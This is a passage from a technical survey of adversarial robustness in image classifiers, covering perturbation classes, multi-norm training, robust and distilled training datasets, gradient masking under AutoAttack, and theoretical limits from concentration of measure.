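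These theorems assume very wide networks and very long training, so they don't show that reweighting never matters. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies how it can help before training converges. Another exception is a loss that falls more slowly than the logistic loss for confident correct predictions. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, repeated the test on six digits with such a loss, and the normalized parameters from the different methods kept moving apart. Real networks fall between these cases. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that reweighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. Zhai and colleagues point to large empirical comparisons in which reweighting rarely improved much on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

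None of this applies directly to adversarial perturbations, because they change which inputs can occur (the support of the data), while reweighting changes only how often each existing input occurs. In the regression example, moving the first input from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0.5) while keeping its target changes the solution from (1, −1, 0) to about (1.11, −0.78, −0.22). Zhai and colleagues likewise conclude that the final model depends on the training samples and the starting point, and they recommend data augmentation or pretraining on larger datasets to change the outcome.

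For a network large enough to fit every example, the choice of perturbed images in P_mix therefore matters, but their exact proportions may hardly matter. Theorem 2 relies on those proportions to make the gradients cancel. Once the network fits every image, each gradient is close to zero by itself, so their weighted sum is close to zero whatever the proportions.

Słowik and Bottou suggest a way to make the weights matter again. They treat regularization as data augmentation, which replaces each training example with a small cloud of examples around it. The risk includes the network's errors throughout the cloud, and if the network can't remove them all, the weights affect which ones remain. For robustness, the shape of the cloud is crucial, as the earlier failure of training on random noise shows.

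## How the answer depends on the perturbations and losses one accepts

Every result so far starts from a given perturbation class. Someone has to choose that class, and Słowik and Bottou object to the optimistic reading of their own theorem because P_mix changes with the choice. Their argument has four steps:

1. The equivalent distribution depends on the perturbation class and on the calibration constants, which allow for differences in difficulty.
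2. If the class is too narrow, imperceptible attacks outside it can still fool the model.
3. If the class is too broad, it includes changes that a person would notice. These can dominate the worst case unless the constants allow for them.
4. Nobody can find the right constants by studying each perturbation separately, because there are uncountably many.

They conclude that robust training moves the original problem into the choice of class and constants, so no single dataset is the right one.

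### A different dataset for each attacker

The earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones illustrates the first step. The original attacker could change each feature by up to 0.2. A second attacker can change each feature by up to 0.05, and a third can make any changes whose Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 0.5. Each attacker has its own P_mix, and ordinary logistic regression on each P_mix gives a different classifier. The table shows the robust accuracy of all three classifiers.

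| Attacker | Strong and weak means in P_mix | Classifier for max norm 0.05 | Classifier for max norm 0.2 | Classifier for Euclidean norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Max norm 0.2 | 0.80 and 0 | 68.6% | 94.5% | 38.9% |
| Euclidean norm 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.065 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 96.6% |

The best classifier against each attacker is the one trained on that attacker's P_mix. The Euclidean attacker does the most damage by shrinking all the means by the same factor, which leaves the proportions of the best weights unchanged. The ordinary classifier is therefore the most robust against this attacker, although it does worse than chance against changes of 0.2 per feature.

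### Norms and human perception

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. If some norm did match human perception, the answer's dependence on the choice of norm would matter little.

A small max-norm distance isn't necessary for two images to look alike, because a slight rotation or shift barely changes how an image looks but changes nearly all its pixel values. In one example, a network classifies a slightly transformed horse as a truck. At least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values differ from the original, and at least one differs by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the max-norm budget to 0.87 wouldn't fix this, since a budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform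 grey.

To show that a small norm isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to mislead only a network, and some saw images altered within a similar budget to mislead people too. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Size of the change | Unaltered images | Attacks on the network only | Changes meant to mislead people too |
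|---|---|---|---|
| About 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean norm 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Max norm 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues had a team member edit images of digits by hand, for instance to make one digit look like another. An attacker allowed changes this large can therefore change what an image shows while its label stays the same. They warn that min-max training on such images may teach a network to label images differently than people do.

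However, these budgets are large. A max norm of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a Euclidean norm of 6 is 12 times the 0.5 common in later work. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the usual perturbation classes are too narrow than that they are too broad.

Other attacks also show that these classes are too narrow. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) replaced the norm with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look, and broke adversarially trained classifiers with images of better visual quality. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested defences on ImageNet against attacks not used in training and found little robustness.

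### Studying each perturbation separately

When the distributions are subgroups of people, Słowik and Bottou propose a practical remedy that starts with training the best possible model for each subgroup in isolation. If a model's performance on its subgroup is unacceptable, the next step is to find out why, since worst-case training can't do better there. Otherwise, the risks of these models serve as calibration constants for training one model that does almost as well on every subgroup. The last step is to deploy that model cautiously and look among its worst errors for subgroups that the first step missed.

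With K subgroups, this takes K extra training runs. For adversarial perturbations, it would take one run for every map φ. Even if we count only integer pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions at κ = 8/255.

Besides the number of maps, another obstacle is that the recipe can fail to detect when the perturbation class is too broad. Suppose an attacker's budget is large enough to make every 3 look like an 8 and every 8 look like a 3. A model trained on only the original images or only the swapped ones can learn the labels without error, so both calibration constants are zero. But no single model can be right more than half the time on both datasets, because an image that looks like a 3 has a different label in each.

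One way to avoid both obstacles is to treat a whole type of attack as the unit. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy any model achieves under that attack, estimated by adversarial training. This is close to calibration, but uses a ratio of accuracies instead of a difference between risks. It also handles the swapped digits better, because the attacker can choose the most damaging map after seeing the model.

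Dai and colleagues tested 16 defences against nine types of attack, including colour changes and small spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. Existing defences had made progress on average, but every one did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. The benchmark covers only 180 attacks, and choosing them is part of specifying which perturbations a model should withstand.

### Training against several norms

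Researchers have also enlarged the class of allowed perturbations by combining norms, usually the max norm, the Euclidean norm and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker with an L1 limit of 12 can change 12 of an image's numbers from 0 to 1, which exceeds the usual max-norm limit. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 stays within the usual max-norm limit but has an L1 norm of about 92, so neither the L1 class nor the max-norm class contains the other.

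Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained the first CIFAR-10 network to resist ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations at once. At each iteration of the attack, their method tries a step for each norm and keeps the step that raises the loss most. They compared it with training on the average loss over three separate attacks.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Max norm only | Euclidean norm only | Average of three attacks | Combined attack |
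|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.3% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| Max norm 0.03 | 50.7% | 28.3% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| Euclidean norm 0.5 | 57.3% | 61.6% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| L1 norm 12 | 16.0% | 46.6% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Strongest of all attacks | 15.6% | 27.5% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The network trained with the combined attack was 2.7 points less accurate under the max norm and 2.2 points less accurate on clean images than the network trained for the max norm alone, but 31.4 points more accurate against the strongest of all the attacks. The combined attack also takes more computation, since each step tries three moves.

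Later work also finds trade-offs between norms. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) found that one pass of training on L1 attacks removed much of a network's max-norm robustness. They added a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions similar under both attacks. Their best accuracies against all three norms were 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Some robustness carried over to attacks outside the training class, but accuracy against a set of unseen attacks was only 26.1%.

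In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use a network whose parts specialize in clean images or in different norms, rather than one set of weights for every norm. The network chooses a part for each input. An attacker can try to steer an image to a part that is weak against the attack, so they exclude parts with poor worst-case robustness. Under the strongest of the three attacks, the network's accuracy exceeded that of the best earlier method they tested by 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100.

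Most leading models are still trained against one norm, and their scores depend heavily on that norm. In *Auto-ART*, a 2026 study of robustness testing, the robust accuracy of ten models from a public leaderboard fell by an average of 12.3 points when the tests covered several norms instead of only the max norm. Under the worst norm for each model, the average drop was 23.5 points.

### Distances closer to human vision

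A better measure of visual similarity could replace the norms. SSIM is one candidate, but Sharif and colleagues found that it gave the slightly transformed horse a similarity of only 0.36 to the original, out of a maximum of 1, and gave 0.89 to two images of different animals. Combining several flawed measures doesn't necessarily help either. If we require an image to pass every test, we exclude some changes that people can't see, and if we require it to pass only one, we allow some changes that they can see.

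Newer distances are learned from human judgments. LPIPS, the best known, compares how two images activate the inner layers of a neural network, with weights fitted to people's ratings of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS to define a perturbation class in place of the true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute efficiently.

A distance computed by a neural network has adversarial examples of its own. *E-LPIPS* (2019) reports pairs of images that look different to people but are close under LPIPS, one such distance, and pairs that look almost identical but are far apart. If the perturbation class contains all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, the first kind of error makes the class too broad and the second makes it too narrow. *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training to make the distance more robust, but this training requires its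 own perturbation class, so one must still choose which changes to allow.

Another approach is to infer the class of perturbations from the data. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which guarantees that small changes can't alter the result. Standard smoothing uses equal noise in every direction. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead uses more noise in the directions where an image's nearest neighbours in the dataset vary more. The guarantee then covers an ellipsoid that extends further along natural changes, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray. For radar images, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces the noise with views of the object from other angles. This improved accuracy on clean images and under every attack tested.

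These methods make the class more meaningful, but it still depends on choices such as the number of neighbours and the amount of noise. It now also depends on the dataset, so if the dataset contains few examples of some natural change, the ellipsoid will be too short in that direction.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

The form of the family of distributions can matter more than its size. Some families contain only reweighted versions of the training data, within a limit on an f-divergence. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how unevenly one distribution reweights another. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that in classification, worst-case training over such a family gives the same classifier as ordinary training.

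Suppose we measure loss by counting errors, and the adversary can at most double the weight of any example. It will put the extra weight on misclassified examples, so a classifier with an error of 5% has a worst-case error of 10%, and one with 8% has 16%. The ranking of classifiers doesn't change, so the one with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues proved this for f-divergence families in general, apart from ties when the worst-case error reaches 100%.

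An adversary that must reweight whole groups can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the earlier example of a majority and a minority, the ordinary classifier had accuracies of 97% and 58%, and the worst-case solution had 83% and 82%. If the majority makes up 90% of the data, the two classifiers' overall errors are 6.9% and 17.1%. Doubling the weight of the errors raises these to 13.8% and 34.2%, so the ordinary classifier is still better. But if the adversary must choose one of the two groups, the errors are 42% and 18%, and the worst-case solution is better.

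For smooth training losses, Hu and colleagues have a result similar to Słowik and Bottou's theorem. If a model has a single real-valued output, any stationary point of the worst-case loss is also a stationary point of ordinary training on the original data with a steeper loss, which penalizes bad mistakes more. For example, under a Kullback–Leibler limit of a suitable size, the adversary weights each example in proportion to e^ℓ, where ℓ is the example's loss. If ℓ is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score for the correct label, then e^ℓ times the gradient of ℓ equals the gradient of exp(−m). We can therefore describe the same solution as logistic regression on reweighted data or as training with the exponential loss on the original data.

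Finding an equivalent distribution doesn't show that the original data caused the vulnerability, because a different loss on the original data can have the same stationary point.

To model adversarial perturbations, the family of distributions must allow examples to move. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a Wasserstein ball that, unlike the infinity-Wasserstein ball, limits the average cost of the moves. It keeps labels fixed by assigning an infinite cost to changing them.

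In practice, they replace the limit with a penalty. The attacker maximizes the loss minus γ times the transport cost, so it makes a large change only if that raises the loss enough to offset the penalty. In Słowik and Bottou's terms, this is a calibrated worst-case problem in which the constant for each distribution is γ times its Wasserstein distance from the training data. This formula gives constants for infinitely many distributions without training a separate model for each. But if the distance is a poor model of perception, the constants will be poor too.

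Suppose the loss on an example z is (z − w)² and the penalty for moving it from z₀ is γ(z − z₀)². The best attack moves the example away from w by 1/(γ − 1) times its original distance from w. This is a quarter of the distance at γ = 5 and the full distance at γ = 2. At γ = 1 or below, the attacker gains without limit by moving the example further.

When γ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss in z, each example has a unique best attack, which removes the ties that made P_mix hard to construct earlier. At a minimum of the penalized problem, the gradient on the attacked dataset is zero, so that dataset is an equivalent distribution. Sinha and colleagues also prove that their training method approaches a stationary point, and they compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantees cover only small to moderate robustness and require smooth activations. Training takes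 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

### The case for a fixed class

The dependence argument doesn't rule out the ideal dataset. Słowik and Bottou define Φ, their set of allowed maps, by a psycho-visual criterion, and Theorem 2 doesn't require a norm. If we could specify exactly which changes people don't notice, the theorem would apply to that class too, under its usual conditions. But nobody has such a specification, and it would probably vary with the viewer and the screen.

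Fixing a norm and a budget makes the problem well posed, so the stationarity and training claims have definite meanings and researchers can compare methods. Before Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with a standard battery of attacks, many papers had overestimated the robustness of their defences. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Maini and colleagues similarly argue for combining norms, since accuracy against the union of the perturbation sets gives all methods a common target.

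Robustness within small norm budgets is also a reasonable minimum requirement. People barely notice changes of 8/255, so a classifier that fails on them can't be robust to all imperceptible changes, though passing doesn't guarantee that it is. A dataset on which ordinary training produced a network that passes this test would be a real advance, even if rotated images still fooled the network.

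## Ordinary training on datasets built to give robustness

Several teams have tried to build a dataset like this, which is the most direct way to test the training claim. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. With labels y of −1 and 1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each image to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

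In the earlier example with 101 features, the strong feature is robustly useful, while the weak ones are useful but not robust. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that if only robust features predicted the label, ordinary training would produce a robust network.

### Keeping only the features a robust network uses

They built such a training set from CIFAR-10 as follows:

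1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with min-max training against changes of Euclidean norm up to 0.5. Let g(x) be the activations of its last hidden layer on image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x′ at random, whatever its class.
3. Change x′ over 1,000 gradient steps so that its activations come close to g(x), keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
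4. Give the resulting image the label y.

The new image resembles x in the features that the robust network uses. Its other features should still come from x′, whose class is unrelated to y, so they no longer predict the label. This assumes that the gradient steps do not change those other features.

The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on several versions of the data and tested on the real CIFAR-10 test images.

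| Training | Clean | Euclidean norm 0.25 | Euclidean norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Min-max, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set started from noise instead of x′ | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, set built with a non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a fairly accurate network that was far more robust than one trained on the original images, though much less robust than one produced by min-max training. The last row is a control that uses the same construction with an ordinary network in step 1. The robustness disappears, so the construction does not produce robustness by itself. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one in step 1, which suggests that the images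 do more than encode one network's weights.

The constructed images differ from real photographs, which explains part of the shortfall. At a norm of 0.25, one network had 77.3% robust accuracy on its own training images, 62.5% on new images constructed from the test set, and 48.3% on the real test set.

The robust set is not an equivalent distribution in the sense of Theorem 2. The construction does not ensure that the new image stays within the attacker's budget of x, or that the average gradient is zero at the robust network's weights.

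### Learning from images with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also built datasets in which only non-robust features predict the label. They chose a target class for each image, changed the image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean norm so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and labeled it with that class. A picture that people would recognize as a dog might therefore be labeled "cat".

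They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when the targets were random and 43.7% when the target was always the next class in the list, compared with 10% for guessing. In the set with fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible content of the images would choose the wrong class on the test, so the networks must have learned the right associations from the small perturbations. Adversarial perturbations therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs. This supports part of the diagnosis claim, because it shows that the original data contain useful features that an attacker can reverse.

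The same features may explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed targets. Those that learned more from it were also more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to attacks made for the network used to produce the perturbations.

In a 2019 discussion of these results in the journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features. These examples do not transfer between models, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Vulnerability can therefore have other causes. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that networks will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use.

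A perturbation towards "cat" may also make an image's robust features slightly more cat-like. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy when the targets are random. It can't easily explain the result with fixed targets, where the robust features favour the wrong class. Goh also pointed out that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can give a feature that counts as useful and non-robust but contains no new information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues reply that if all non-robust features were like this, networks trained on the wrongly labeled images would not have generalized.

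### A simple model in which the right data exist

Ilyas and colleagues also analyze two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. When the features are independent, a classifier fitted by maximum likelihood weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 10, so an attacker moves the score ten times as far by changing the second feature as by changing the first by the same amount.

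For an attacker with a Euclidean budget, they solve a slightly relaxed version of the robust problem. For small enough budgets, the fitted means stay the same, but each variance s becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls roughly as the budget grows. At λ = 10, the variances in the example become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The robust classifier no longer depends so heavily on the fragile feature.

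With enough data, maximum likelihood recovers the true means and variances. Ordinary training on normally distributed data with variances of 1.19 and 0.137 would therefore return this robust classifier, so the training claim holds in this model. This dataset is the original with added noise, which obscures most of the signal in the fragile feature.

### Optimizing a dataset against an attacker

Building the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues requires a network that is already robust. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to do without one by optimizing the dataset itself. In this bilevel problem, the inner level trains a model on the dataset, and the outer level changes the dataset to make the trained model more robust.

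Training a new network after every change to the data would be far too slow. They use kernel regression instead, for which the trained model has a formula:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

Here X is the set of training images, Y contains their labels, and K measures how similar two images are. With a neural tangent kernel, the formula describes the result of training an infinitely wide network. Their algorithm starts with a subset of the real training data and repeats these steps:

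1. Draw a batch of real images and attack them, using the gradient of the current model's loss.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images.
3. Adjust the pixels and labels of the dataset to lower that loss.

They then trained ordinary neural networks on the optimized data. Under gradient attacks, these networks looked more robust than networks given min-max training. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, a small convolutional network had 97.2% accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 95.8% for the same network after min-max training. But under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, the network trained on the optimized data had 0% accuracy, while the one given min-max training had 88.8%.

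The same thing happened on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for two networks with a max-norm budget of 8/255. For comparison, Tsilivis and colleagues built a max-norm version of Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset, which the table includes.

| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary, optimized set | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
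| Small convolutional network | Ordinary, robust set | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| Small convolutional network | Min-max, original images | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| VGG11 | Ordinary, optimized set | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| VGG11 | Ordinary, robust set | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| VGG11 | Min-max, original images | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |

### How vanishing gradients imitate robustness

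The gradient attack failed because the networks were extremely confident. Suppose a classifier has two classes and logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score for the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the gradient of m multiplied by −1/(1 + exp(m)). The size of this factor is 0.27 at m = 1 but only about 0.000000002 at m = 20. At m = 20, software that computes this size in single precision as one minus the predicted probability gets exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would reverse the prediction.

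The individual attacks in AutoAttack show that such changes existed. The small convolutional network trained on the optimized set had 66.33% accuracy under the attack that follows the gradient of the usual loss. But its accuracy was 0.00% under an attack that uses rescaled differences between the class scores, which confidence does not affect, and 0.03% under an attack that tries random changes without using gradients.

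The training history also suggests that confidence is the cause. This network's accuracy under gradient attacks began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when its training loss had already reached zero. As training continued, the gradients shrank around correctly classified test images and grew around misclassified ones. With min-max training, by contrast, the loss fell for both groups.

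Researchers had seen hidden gradients before, mostly in defences that added randomness or non-differentiable steps to a network. Here, changing the training data was enough to cause them. While optimizing the dataset, Tsilivis and colleagues tried attacking with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, but AutoAttack accuracy was still 0% for the small network and 2.11% for VGG11.

### How much of the earlier result survives

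Tsilivis and colleagues also tested, with four networks, the robust set that Ilyas and colleagues released. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was between 0.2% and 6.9% at a Euclidean norm of about 0.5, and between 7.2% and 26.3% at about 0.25. These figures are far below the original 21.9% and 48.2%, although some robustness may remain at the smaller norm.

The comparison is inexact because the networks differ. Ilyas and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with gradient attacks of up to 2,500 steps, and with a different loss based on score differences, which should be less sensitive to the network's confidence. None of these attacks lowered accuracy by more than two points. They could not use AutoAttack, which appeared the following year. Tsilivis and colleagues trained other architectures for up to 2,000 passes through the data and chose the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy under gradient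 attacks. That choice may favour networks whose gradients vanish.

Their results therefore show that training on the robust set doesn't reliably produce robust networks, but they don't establish how robust the original ResNet-50 was. They also don't cast doubt on the experiments with wrong labels, because those measured accuracy on unaltered images, which vanishing gradients don't affect.

### Saving the attacks from min-max training

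A simpler approach is to save the attacked images that min-max training produces and use them as a fixed dataset. In an experiment of this kind, Tian and Mao (2023, *On Robust Overfitting*) saved a network at many checkpoints during min-max training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. For each checkpoint, they attacked all the training and test images once. They then trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the attacked test images.

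Between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, this error rose from 3.6% to 23.89%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. The attacked datasets therefore became harder to learn from as min-max training went on. The rise coincided with robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting more robust on its training images while the gap between training and test performance widens.

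To explain this, Tian and Mao measure how much an attack scatters nearby images. They take two random points near the same image, attack both, and average the squared distance between the results. They call this average the local dispersion and prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss that grows with its square root. As training progressed, attacks moved images less far but in more varied directions, so the dispersion increased. Two similar images could become less alike after the attack, which makes it harder to generalize from one to the other.

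These errors help test whether the checkpoint network and the attacked data form a saddle point. If they did, no other network could have a lower expected loss on that data. The checkpoint network's error on the attacked test images is its own robust error, which, according to Tian and Mao, can be as high as 44.19% for min-max training on CIFAR-10. A new network's error of 23.89% on such images is much lower. This suggests that ordinary training on saved attacks finds a different and better-fitting solution, although the experiment compares error rates instead of losses. The errors don't measure the new networks' robustness, because Tian and Mao did not attack those networks.

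Such a solution may have no robustness. In the example with 101 features, the classifier trained on the full attack correctly classifies 99.5% of the attacked data, compared with 94.5% for the robust classifier. However, the robust accuracy of the classifier trained on the attack is 0.01%.

One could also keep the original images and change only the labels, by training a new network to reproduce a robust network's predicted probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues thought this might work, but they wanted to change only the images. The robust network is optimal on such data by the self-labelling argument, though training may find a different network. Predicted probabilities are not enough by themselves, since defensive distillation, an early defence, used them as labels and Tsilivis and colleagues describe it as ultimately unsuccessful.

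### Distilling a dataset into a few robust images

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. It was not originally designed for robustness, but *DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark for distilled datasets, found that networks trained on distilled sets were more robust than networks trained on the original sets, and that smaller distilled sets gave better robust accuracy. Several teams have since tried to build robustness into the distilled images.

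Using a robust network during distillation does not work well by itself. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*. Min-max training with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 reduced clean accuracy with ten images per class from 42.42% to 12.81%, close to chance.

They had more success by penalizing curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. To second order, an attack of size ρ raises the loss by at most ρ times the length of the gradient plus ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. They dropped the gradient term, arguing that it is small near an optimum, and kept the curvature low during distillation. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.99% to 19.69%. Under one of their other attacks, accuracy was 58.67%, which is higher than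 the clean accuracy of 57.93%. That attack was clearly not finding the worst changes, since an attacker could have brought accuracy down to the clean level by leaving every image unchanged.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, recorded how a network's weights changed during min-max training. They then adjusted synthetic images until ordinary training on them moved a network's weights along a similar path. With ten CIFAR-10 images per class, the method at first gave only 4.80% accuracy under a gradient attack at 4/255, slightly worse than the 5.55% from matching ordinary training. They attributed this to large swings in the weights during min-max training. Averaging the weights over time raised accuracy to 11.85%. With one image per class, accuracy was 12.21% under AutoAttack.

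These scores are barely better than the 10% robust accuracy that a classifier gets on CIFAR-10 by always giving the same answer. The low scores also make it hard to interpret the finding that smaller distilled sets give more robustness. A network trained on very few images may be less sensitive to perturbations partly because it has learned less.

The latest methods are not much better at this budget. *ROME is Forged in Adversity* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reported gains of nearly 40% on its own measure of robustness. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced C²R, which focuses on the attacked images where the correct class has the smallest lead over the other classes. It compared C²R with ROME and with D⁴M, a method that generates typical images of each class and has no robustness objective. The table shows the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 from that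 comparison.

| Method | Images per class | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 1 | 23.39% | 7.88% | 1.93% |
| ROME | 1 | 33.25% | 19.37% | 12.24% |
| C²R | 1 | 35.04% | 21.20% | 13.36% |
| D⁴M | 50 | 69.81% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
| ROME | 50 | 60.21% | 18.99% | 3.10% |
| C²R | 50 | 64.73% | 22.49% | 3.56% |

With one image per class, the robust methods clearly help. With 50 images per class, C²R has almost the same robust accuracy as D⁴M but lower clean accuracy. At the usual budget of 8/255, C²R with 50 images per class has 2.58% accuracy under one gradient attack and 0.17% under another. The small convolutional network that Tsilivis and colleagues trained with min-max training had 26.18% accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

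Networks trained on distilled data therefore keep some robustness under AutoAttack, mostly at small perturbation budgets. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attack designed for these networks might lower the figures further. The comparison with min-max training also doesn't cleanly test fixed datasets in general, because 50 images per class is only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

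### What a direct test would require

The training claim has little experimental support so far for deep networks. None of these datasets has made ordinary training match min-max training under strong attacks. But these failures don't rule out a better dataset, and no team has trained on P_mix itself. The robust set and the optimized set contain images that may lie outside the attacker's budget. Tian and Mao used a single attack on each image, which generally doesn't make the average gradient zero. The distilled sets contain too few images to represent moved copies of the whole training set.

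A direct test would start with a network from min-max training. For every training image, one would collect many different attacks of about equal strength, then look for mixing proportions that bring the average gradient at the network's weights as close to zero as possible. The resulting mixture would approximate P_mix, but finding it would take a lot of computation because the gradient has millions of components.

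One could then run ordinary training on this dataset, starting near the robust network's weights, to see whether they are at a minimum or at a saddle that training leaves. A second run from random weights would test whether such training gives robustness. One would have to test the final networks with attacks that don't depend on the gradient of the training loss, since high confidence could otherwise be mistaken for robustness again.

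## Data distributions on which no classifier is robust

If no classifier can be robust on a task, no training set can produce one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed this as one of four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm is vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
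3. Limited data would be enough, but the computation is intractable.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If no robust classifier exists, the data distribution and the perturbation class fully explain the vulnerability, whatever the model or training method. For some distributions, every classifier is provably vulnerable. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that images are such a case, because people seem to classify them robustly with few errors. They argue that computation may be the obstacle instead, and they construct a task where it is.

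### Why a high-dimensional cube is hard to divide

These proofs rely on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that fills half the space comes very close to nearly all of the other half. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give an example with images of pure noise, whose d pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if the values add up to more than d/2, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors on clean images, but if the attacker can change each value by up to ε, its robust error is at least

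1 − 1/(4dε²).

For images of CIFAR-10 size (d = 3,072) and ε = 8/255, the bound is about 92%. It is this high because variations in independent pixels mostly cancel out, so the average pixel value of a noise image has a standard deviation of only 0.005 around 0.5. The attacker can shift that average by 0.031, or about six standard deviations, which is enough to fool the classifier on all but a few images in a billion. The bound is looser than this partly because the proof uses 1/4 for the variance of a uniform pixel, when the actual variance is 1/12.

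The lowest achievable robust error depends on the labels as much as on the images. If the label depends only on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5, the best classifier's robust error is just 2ε, or 6.3%.

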